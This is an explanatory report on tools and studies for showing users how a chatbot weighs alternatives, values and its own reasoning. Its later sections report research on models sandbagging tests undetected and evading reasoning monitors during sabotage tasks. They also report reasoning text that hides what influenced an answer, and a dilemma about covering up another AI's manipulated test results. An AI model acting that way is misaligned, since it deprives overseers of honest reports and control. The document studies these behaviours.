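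Contradictions can also appear within one reply. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One said its inconsistency on simple questions made them trust it less. Only three of the 12 explanations that supported wrong answers in a follow-up experiment contradicted themselves, so a reader who relied on spotting contradictions would have missed the other nine.

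Layout matters once there are more than a handful of answers. Reif and colleagues compared GROVE's graph with a plain list in three online experiments with 47, 44 and 40 participants. With the graph, people judged faster and more accurately which of two sets of outputs was more varied, and they strongly preferred it for this task. They were more accurate with the list when they had to identify specific differences between two sets or understand a single set in detail. Participants wanted both, with the graph as an overview and the list for reading. The user with $8,000 needs detail, so a short list of distinct recommendations would probably serve them better than a graph.

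### Why a model may give the same answer every time

Participants in Lee and colleagues' study treated agreement between samples as a reason to believe the AI, and almost all of them followed it. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because training can make samples agree without making the answer better founded.

A model that has only learned to predict text reproduces much of the variety in what people write. Later training rewards the replies that people, or a model trained on their judgements, rate more highly. In one common form of this training, the ideal outcome is

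new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where r is an answer's rating and β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the old probabilities were 50% for paying off the loan, 30% for investing and 20% for asking about the interest rate, with ratings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. If β is 0.1, the new probabilities are about 92%, 7% and 0.2%. The raters may have preferred the first answer only slightly, and perhaps just for its reassuring tone, but someone who asked ten times would now usually see it at least nine times. Finding the question about the rate would take roughly 1,200 samples for a 95% chance, where 14 would have been enough before.

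Real models show this kind of narrowing in tasks with no right answer. When Reif and colleagues requested short biographies of a made-up historical figure, most of the characters were called Elara. The full name "Elara Voss" did not appear in public records or published text before 2023, but it is now so common in generated fiction that some people treat it as a sign of AI writing. Reif and colleagues cite work that traces part of this loss of variety to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Other studies they cite found heavy repetition both within a model and between different models, so asking a second chatbot is not a fully independent check.

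If 19 of 20 samples recommended paying off a loan, a display that reported "95% agreement" would encourage users to treat the agreement as evidence that the advice is good. The figure measures how consistently the model gives that answer. It would be a good guide to the quality of the advice only if someone had checked, on similar questions, that the model was right more often when its samples agreed.

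Asking for several answers in one reply can bring back some of the variety. When a user requests five different recommendations, the model generates each one based partly on those before it, so repeating the most common advice would not meet the request. The question about the interest rate might well appear on the list. But the list doesn't show how likely the model was to give each answer when asked for only one. The fifth item could be something the model would almost never recommend otherwise, or a contrived option it produced only to reach five. Giving the model different roles to play doesn't guarantee variety either. One researcher whom Reif and colleagues interviewed was building a panel of simulated scientific experts and worried that they were "all giving the same advice".

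Such a list is still useful to someone making a decision, as a set of things to consider. It doesn't show how strongly the model favours any item, which is the only thing resampling can show.

### Replaying the same random draws

A user who sees several alternatives will want to know what would have changed the answer. Suppose they add that the loan charges 3%, and the advice changes from "pay" to "invest". The new information may have caused the change, or the software may have drawn a different token by chance. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, separate these two causes by keeping the random draws fixed.

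Their method relies on the Gumbel-max trick. Instead of drawing a token directly from the probabilities, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. If it computes each random number as

g = −ln(−ln u)

with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1, every token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Take the scores 2, 1 and 0 for "pay", "invest" and "it depends", and suppose the random numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1, 1.9 and 0.3, so the answer is "pay". Now suppose the mention of 3% changes the scores to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.2. With the same random numbers, the totals become 1.3, 2.5 and 0.5, and the answer is "invest". Since luck was identical in both runs, the change in scores must account for the difference.

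Chatbots do not normally record their random numbers, so Ravfogel and colleagues reconstruct values that could have produced the observed text. For each token, the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution located at the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is 2.41 for the scores 2, 1 and 0.
2. Draw a total for every other token from its own Gumbel distribution, allowing only values below the winning total.
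3. Subtract the original scores, which leaves the random numbers.

Many sets of random numbers fit an observed "pay", so repeating the procedure gives a range of possible replays.

Ravfogel and colleagues used it to study changes to a model. They tested a version of GPT-2 XL that had been edited, using other researchers' method, to place the Louvre in Rome. When they replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris, only 54.6% of the replays moved it to Rome. Unrelated details also changed. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. In another comparison, instruction tuning of Llama 3 8B changed a description of an Egyptian weightlifter into one of a squash player.

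Part of this happens because one changed word affects everything after it. The random numbers are also tied to positions in the text, so if the new reply is one word longer, the number that helped select "loan" in the original applies to a different point in the sentence. A user who compared two full replies would therefore see many differences that have little to do with the interest rate, even if both replies used the same random numbers.

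There is a deeper objection. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a model's probabilities do not determine what it would have answered. That also depends on how randomness enters the process, and several mechanisms can produce exactly the same probabilities. Besides the Gumbel method, software can lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and choose the one on which a single random number falls. It can also make sense to treat the changed question as a new event, with a fresh draw. For the example above, given that the first answer was "pay", the three assumptions lead to different predictions about the answer to the changed question:

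| Assumption about the randomness | "pay" | "invest" | "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| Same Gumbel numbers | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| Same point on the line | 53% | 47% | 0% |

All three exactly match the model's behavior on either question alone. Beckers gives a more extreme case with two possible answers. One mechanism makes the answer certain to change and another makes it certain to stay the same, yet no amount of ordinary testing could distinguish the two mechanisms.

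Beckers prefers the fresh draw, which means running the model again on the changed question. This works with any chatbot, whereas replaying requires access to the scores and the sampling method. He adds that the Gumbel method favours answers close to the original. That helps when comparing two models without noise, but it makes it harder to find changes that would have made a difference.

For an end user, his choice seems right. The person with the loan wants to know what the model recommends, and how often, when people mention a 3% rate. Ten fresh answers with the rate and ten without would give them a rough idea. The replay addresses only what would have happened on that one occasion, and it relies on an assumption that the user can't check. With fresh answers, the user or the model still has to decide which changes to the question are worth trying.

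### Actions an agent did not take

The alternatives matter more when the model is acting as an agent, which means it carries out steps such as sending messages or moving money. If the user let an agent manage the $8,000, it might transfer the whole sum to the lender instead of asking for confirmation first. A display of both options could help prevent this mistake only if it appeared before the transfer, since afterwards it would just explain what had happened.

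Listing an agent's options by token probability can be badly misleading, because the same token may stand for different actions. Pona and colleagues illustrate this with a text adventure in which the agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. Someone then asks what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the random draws makes option 2 more likely because the agent chose that token before, so facing the lion is predicted to be more likely because the agent hid from the bear.

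Their remedy is to reason about what an action means, here whether it is cautious or courageous. A classifier or a second language model first labels each option. The method then uses the label of the action the agent took to estimate how likely a cautious act is in the new situation, and divides that probability among the cautious options in proportion to the agent's own preferences. Suppose the agent would choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, where options 1 and 3 are cautious and option 2 is facing the lion. If the agent's caution with the bear raises the estimate for caution from 60% to 80%, options 1 and 3 rise to 40% each and option 2 falls to 20%.

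In a larger test, Pona and colleagues used 250 short biographies written by GPT-2 XL. They shifted the model's activations from writing about men toward writing about women, and checked whether each person's profession stayed the same. The profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-based replay and in 4% with their method. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they specified profession as the thing to preserve and then scored the method on it. When a language model chose the categories to preserve instead, the figures were 38% and 12%.

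The user would also learn different things depending on the labels. With "cautious" and "courageous", hiding from a bear and climbing a tree count as the same choice. For the agent with the savings, a designer might label actions by whether the user could reverse them. Asking for confirmation and moving the money to an easy-access account would then have the same label, and paying the lender would have a different one.

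## Measuring and showing how a model weighs competing aims

Labels such as "cautious" and "reversible" sort an agent's options, but they don't show how much weight the model gives caution relative to its other aims. A language model stores no list of priorities that a display could print, so designers can only offer substitutes. Three are available, and any of them could appear on a screen as "the model's priorities", though each describes something different. The developer's written rules about which aim should win describe what the developer wants. Weights that researchers fit to the model's choices describe how it tends to choose. Scores for how much each part of the input influenced the output describe what the model responded to in one case.

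### Rules that developers write down

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. Developers use such documents in training, and a designer could quote the relevant rule beside an answer without access to the model. One such rule ranks messages in the gpt-oss models, but it doesn't settle conflicts between aims such as caution and directness.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well a model's written rules settle conflicts of this kind. They paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph, without caveats, promising that a move to the cloud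 will cut IT costs by 50%. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 such requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the team used the scale to score all twelve answers. They used the standard deviation of the scores to measure how much the models disagreed.

Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The team then had three judge models check answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. A majority of the judges faulted all five answers 0.7% of the time when the five models largely agreed, and 9.7% of the time when the models disagreed most. If five different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules probably conflict. For example, under the Model Spec, models were supposed to assume the user's best intentions but also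 to withhold risky information, so a request with both a dangerous and a legitimate use might have no fully compliant answer.

The judges often disagreed too. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applicants, and the chatbot gave a simplified teaching example. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer, but o3 faulted it for lacking a financial disclaimer, citing the rule "Avoid regulated advice". A user who saw that rule beside an answer to the savings question could not tell from it how cautious the answer was supposed to be.

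These tests used the 2025 Model Spec and models of that time, so OpenAI may since have resolved some of the contradictions. Even a consistent rule would only describe how the developer wants the model to behave, and training may not produce that behavior.

### Weights fitted to a model's choices

To find out what balance a model strikes in practice, researchers have to observe its behaviour. They can estimate the balance in four steps:

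1. Write pairs of answers that differ by known amounts on chosen attributes, such as caution and directness.
2. Have the model choose between the answers in each pair, several times and in both orders.
3. Find the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.
4. Check how well those weights predict choices between new pairs.

A common formula for the probability that the model picks answer A over answer B is

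P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w·Δx))

Here Δx is how much A exceeds B on an attribute, w is that attribute's weight, and Σ adds up the products for all attributes.

For the savings question, suppose a more cautious answer has more warnings and safeguards, and a more direct one makes a plainer recommendation. Answer A is to set aside an emergency fund and then compare rates, and answer B is to pay off the loan. A is one unit more cautious than B and one unit less direct. If the weights are 1.2 for caution and 0.6 for directness, the sum is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and P(A) is 0.65.

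In practice the researcher infers the weights from the model's choices. If the model picks the more cautious answer in 65 of 100 such pairs, the logarithm of the odds is ln(65/35), or about 0.6. This is only the difference between the weights for caution and directness, so weights of 3.0 and 2.4 would fit as well as 1.2 and 0.6. To find each weight, the researcher needs other pairs, such as ones where both answers are equally direct. If the model picks the more cautious answer in 77 of 100 of those, the weight for caution is ln(77/23), or about 1.2, which leaves 0.6 for directness. Cautious answers in real chats probably tend to be less direct, so a researcher who fits weights to ordinary conversations could easily confuse the effects of caution and directness.

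The final step is to check whether the formula holds. If an answer is two units more direct than its rival and one unit less cautious, the weighted differences cancel out, so the formula predicts a 50% chance that the model will pick it. If the model picked it 80% of the time, either the weights would be wrong or the attributes would not simply add up, as the formula assumes they do.

Showing the weights as shares, such as "caution 67%, directness 33%", gives the balance between the two aims but not how consistently the model follows it. If both weights doubled, the shares would stay the same, but the model would pick answer A 77% of the time instead of 65%.

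A bigger problem is that the balance can change with the topic. Suppose another user asks whether they can drink wine with an antibiotic. Suppose also that the weights are reversed for medical questions, at 0.6 for caution and 1.2 for directness. An answer one unit more cautious and one unit less direct now has a 35% chance of being chosen. Averaging the two topics gives each aim a weight of 0.9, which predicts a 50% chance and is wrong for both topics. This error could do harm, because someone who had learned from money questions that the chatbot leaned towards caution might take a plain "yes" about the wine to mean there was nothing to warn about.

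The numbers are invented, but *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of the values models favour in everyday dilemmas, also finds that the trade-offs depend on context. A more useful display would cover one topic and replace the weights with a frequency, such as "On money questions, this chatbot gives up some directness for more caution about 65 times in 100." Even that would describe how the model chooses between two finished answers, and it may make different trade-offs when it writes its own.

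### How well the fitted weights predict

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) applied this method to four models, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extended reasoning. In one of three themes, the model chose between two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The study fitted weights to the model's choices on 400 problems per theme and tested them on 100 others.

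The weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally was 11% less accurate, so the models did favour some attributes, but much of their behaviour was predictable without knowing which. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the irrelevant attribute almost never ranked as most important.

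This is good evidence that weights can summarise choices on a narrow task. But each option in that task was a short list of graded attributes. A chatbot's financial advice doesn't come in that form, so someone would first have to score each answer for caution and directness, and any error in those scores would carry over into the weights.

### Asking a model for its own weights

A chatbot could also state its weights directly, with no fitting. To check such statements, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to follow randomly drawn weights. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. Each had five weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices without showing them the weights.

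The team then fitted weights to the models' choices on new pairs. The fitted weights correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had mostly worked. The team also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations where they could not look back at their choices. Later, the team trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched the fitted ones.

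| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, guessing the trained weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The reports clearly contained information about the random weights that common sense could not have supplied. But at a correlation of 0.54, they accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights, and even a correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation for people reporting their own weights is around 0.80.

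The last two rows matter most for a chatbot, because they concern preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into the models, but they are also harder to interpret. A model that picks larger condos because people generally like them can correctly report a high weight for size from the same general knowledge, without any access to its own workings. A user may not care how the model arrived at an accurate report, but general knowledge wouldn't help it report unusual preferences, which are the ones most worth showing. The team doesn't claim that the models were introspecting. Training on the choices may also have taught them to describe themselves correctly.

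Freedman and Toni asked models only for the single most important attribute behind each choice. The answer matched the attribute that contributed most according to the fitted weights in 61.0% of cases. This somewhat understates how often the models were right, because in about a fifth of cases the weights predicted the wrong option, so their top attribute supported something the model had not chosen. If almost none of those cases matched, the rate among the rest would be about 76%. Near-ties explain some of the remaining mismatches. When Freedman and Toni used the option the model had actually chosen, disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

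Questions about values in general are much less informative. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 values from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet direct questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values. In one, an AI must decide whether to report that a second AI has manipulated its test results, when shutting down the second AI would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients.

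Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. The researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then compared this ranking of values with the one from the direct questions. The rank correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when they had to act.

With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The models' statements therefore revealed very little about their choices, though the models did not reliably choose the opposite of what they had stated. Part of the gap between statements and choices may come from the comparison itself, because "privacy" is abstract in a direct question but may mean protecting one patient's records in a dilemma. The comparison also relies on another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to decide which values each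 action served. Human annotators mostly agreed with its labels in a sample of 150 dilemmas. Even when the labels are right, an action that protects privacy can differ from the alternative in many other ways that may affect the choice.

The rankings inferred from the models' choices were at least more consistent than their stated rankings, and they showed differences that could matter to users. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. When a student's essay contained signs of trouble at home and the instructions covered only technical grading, Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert a human, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

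### Removing parts of the input

When the model's stated reason and the fitted weights disagree, a researcher can remove the part of the input that each one points to and check whether the choice changes. This can help show which part had more effect.

Attention weights are an easily available but uncertain measure of how much each earlier position in the text influences a model's output. In 2019, researchers disputed whether these weights could serve as explanations. Critics showed that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Defenders replied that the original weights could still be one valid explanation among several. Whichever side is right, a large attention weight does not establish that the output would have changed without that part of the text.

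Freedman and Toni tested this in 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the attribute with the largest fitted contribution. Removing the attribute that the fitted weights identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. When they instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, the choice changed in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively. The fitted weights were therefore the better guide, but the stated attributes also affected some choices.

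A chatbot could run the same test on the savings question by deleting "student" or "$8,000" and checking whether the advice changed. Because its answers vary even when the question stays the same, it would need perhaps 20 runs for each deletion. The scores would also cover only what the user had typed, so the missing interest rate would get no score.

### Whether the preferences hold together

Displaying a model's priorities makes sense only if it has some that last from one question to the next. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that large models do. They gave 23 models forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model favours it. Their formula is

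P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should prefer the first 73% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. Probes could predict the utilities from activations, though this doesn't show that the models use those utilities. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

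The paper's best-known result is a set of exchange rates. The team fitted a curve to each model's utility for different numbers of lives in different countries, then calculated which numbers had equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. A figure like this would alarm a user, but it comes from thousands of bare comparisons between outcomes and doesn't show how the model would answer that user's question.

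In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim more strictly. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking the results, they kept 100 of these seven-version series. Sixteen model configurations then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements.

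When two steps of the same ladder appeared side by side, the models put them in the right order 97.3% of the time on average. But when the researchers compared each step with a statement from outside the ladder, the win rate rose or held steady all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases, and in 80.1% for the best configuration. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 with reasoning on scored 58.6%, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%.

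The 59.5% pass rate sounds worse than it is, because one small dip anywhere makes a ladder fail. If each of the six steps up had a 92% chance of going the right way, independently of the others, only about 60% of ladders would pass. The test can also be too lenient, since a model whose choices don't change from step to step produces a flat line and passes. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had unusually flat curves. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a step's position on the ladder helped predict new choices in nearly every case. The models seem to have real tendencies that are too uneven to support a precise exchange rate.

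*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also finds that fitted utilities predict new choices, with 94.4% accuracy on average across seven models. But it reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour elsewhere. A model's consistency in forced choices is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when a request isn't framed as a choice.

A model's measured priorities also depend on the form of the question. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement, in ten models. It used a psychological questionnaire, concrete conflicts, and conflicts in which the prompt demanded an immediate choice and forbade compromise. Tradition gained importance in all ten models between the questionnaire and the concrete conflicts. Under pressure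 to choose immediately, tradition lost importance in nine of the models and security gained importance in all ten. Any claim about a model's true ranking of values therefore has to specify a situation.

### Letting users set the balance

A user who dislikes the balance might prefer to change it, perhaps with a slider running from "direct" to "cautious". The slider could work in at least three ways. It could add an instruction to the prompt, shift the model's activations along a trait direction, or set the weights in a reward that combines several ratings. The last of these requires a model that has learned, during training, to follow the setting. If λ is the position of the slider, the reward could be

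r = λ · (caution rating) + (1 − λ) · (directness rating)

Suppose a cautious answer to the savings question is rated 0.9 for caution and 0.3 for directness, and a direct answer is rated 0.4 and 0.9. The model originally gave the two equal probability, and training follows the formula in the previous section with β at 0.1. With the slider in the middle, at 0.5, the probability of the cautious answer is 38%. With the slider at 0.7, it is 85%. The slider controls the reward, not the share of cautious answers, so the middle setting favors the direct answer and a small movement has a large effect.

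Prompts can change which values a model expresses. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave the models roles on either side of a conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute over surveillance. They expected a value to score highest when the role favoured it, lower with no role and lowest when the role opposed it. That order held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. In a stronger test, they told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat one value as their "single supreme principle". The chosen value ranked first in all 20 trials, including two in which it had already been first. For GPT-5.2, pleasure rose from last to first.

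These are extreme settings, and the study doesn't test whether a request for slightly more caution produces slightly more of it. GPT-4o also scored the answers for the value named in the prompt, so a model could score well by talking about security without recommending anything safer. Other attempts to steer models have been less successful. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined whether prompts can reliably make models represent particular cultures, as part of a wider check on surveys of models' values. It concluded that current survey methods have significant limitations.

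A control can also have effects beyond those on its label, such as the shortened holiday in the TalkTuner trial. A designer could check for these by refitting the weights at several slider positions. Moving the slider towards "cautious" should raise the weight for caution and lower the weight for directness, but leave unrelated weights, such as the one for accuracy, unchanged.

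## Asking the model to explain itself

A user can ask for all three views without probes, repeated sampling or fitted weights. After the chatbot answers the savings question, they could type, "What did you assume about me, what else did you consider, and what mattered most?" The chatbot might reply that it assumed a loan rate of about 6%, considered recommending an index fund, and put safety ahead of growth. This works with any chatbot and requires almost nothing extra. But the model generates this account the same way it generates any other text, and its training has favoured replies that people rate highly, whether or not they describe the model accurately. The 6% rate may not have affected the original answer, and the model may have mentioned the index fund only because the user asked what else it had considered.

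### Text that looks like an explanation

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a chatbot's account of why it gave an answer is not an explanation. In his view, a true explanation draws on facts about how the system produced the output, such as the activations involved. When someone asks a chatbot for its reasons, the software runs the model again, and the model predicts text that suits the request. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe. He adds that asking for the answer and the reasons in a single message may improve the answer but gives the reasons no better basis.

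One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it said the case was real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyer was asking about the case, not about how ChatGPT worked, but he made a similar mistake by treating a second output as an independent check on the first.

Sarkar's conclusion holds if the model has no access to information about how it produced its answer, but it has some, because attention gives it access to the activations it computed while writing the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model uses those activations to describe itself or just writes something plausible.

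### Planting a state and asking about it

To test whether a model can report an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, met this requirement by creating the state. To find a direction for the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this direction, at a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer during a different conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

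At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A reply counted only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because the model could otherwise have learned about the concept from its own output. In one reply, for example, the model denied any injection, described a mental state "like my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported something odd. The same injections did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

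In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports results for a smaller one. The teams chose layers and strengths differently, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms without injection |
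|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% or more | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The two open models that Lederman and Mahowald tested were much better at detecting an injection than at identifying what was injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", regardless of what the researchers had injected. The detection rates also need some discounting, because the injections sometimes led Qwen to say yes to unrelated questions. At one setting, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both figures were below the detection rate at that setting, so a tendency to say yes does not explain all the detections. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the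 models detect an anomaly and then make up its content. Such a report is little use to someone with a student loan who wants to know what the chatbot assumed, not just that it was in an unusual state.

Models may also hold information that they don't report. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied an injection in its replies even though the logit lens picked up clear signs of it, which faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The suggested reason is that training teaches chatbots to deny having thoughts. If so, a chatbot may say "I made no assumptions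 about you" out of trained habit.

Training can make models much better at this test. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.4% to 85%. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that such training may install a mechanism for this one task and reveal nothing about a general ability to introspect. It also asks whether detection involves any representation of the model's own state, since a model could just react to an irregularity and report it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) supports this last explanation, citing evidence that models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input.

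Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to what a user would ask. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude had written it in reply to an unrelated request. Claude normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" direction into the activations before that word, Claude said it was intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so Claude's account of its reply depended partly on its earlier activations. This is direct evidence that a model can, at least sometimes, draw on its earlier activations when explaining itself.

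Models are still far from being able to answer "What did you assume about me?" dependably. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Even in the successful trials, he could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the concept. The other details it reported, such as a feeling of intrusion, may be made up.

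Researchers have also looked for self-knowledge by comparing a model's account of itself with another model's account of it. The privileged access hypothesis is that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports it, finding that models trained to explain themselves did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. One task was to say which parts of the input had decided an answer, which is close to what a user wants to know. But the models often could not do this before the extra training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a contrary result by Song and others, in which models were no better at working out their own sampling temperature than another model's.

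### Hints and reasoning text

Reasoning text has one advantage over an explanation that the model writes afterwards. The model generates it before the answer, so it can influence the answer. It can still leave out something that mattered. Researchers test for this by planting a hint:

1. Choose a question to which the model reliably gives one answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark about what an expert thinks.
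3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning text in those cases admits that the hint played a part.

Suppose a model recommends paying off a loan in 95 of 100 runs. The user then adds, "My brother says investing is smarter", and the model recommends investing in 60 of 100 runs. It would have recommended investing in only about five of those anyway, so the remark probably changed the other 55. If the reasoning text gives the brother's opinion as a reason in 20 of the 60, the admission rate is a third. In the other 40, the user would read a case for investing that doesn't mention the remark's influence. The test needs a question that the model answers consistently without the remark, because if the model were evenly split, nobody could tell which answers the remark had changed.

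When Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using the hints 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the test has become less informative because it relies on models falling for hints, which they do less as they improve. If a model ignores the brother's remark, the test can't show whether its reasoning text is candid about the things that do influence it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's statement, in the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

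Developers also measure monitorability, which is roughly how well someone who reads the reasoning text can catch a model misbehaving. It fell with OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

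These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. So the results don't show that Astra's reasoning about a loan is less honest than Sol's, but they do weaken one reason for trusting that reasoning. The more control a model has over its reasoning text, the more it can shape that text for a reader, as it can with an ordinary reply, and the less revealing the text becomes.

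### Asking what would have changed the answer

A user can also ask for an input counterfactual, meaning a changed request that would have led the model to a different answer. Suppose the user has now said that the loan charges 8%, and the chatbot recommends paying it off. The user asks, "What is the smallest change that would make you recommend investing?" and it replies, "A rate of 4%." Unlike most claims in an explanation, this one is easy to test, because the user can ask the same question with a 4% rate in a new conversation and see whether the chatbot recommends investing.

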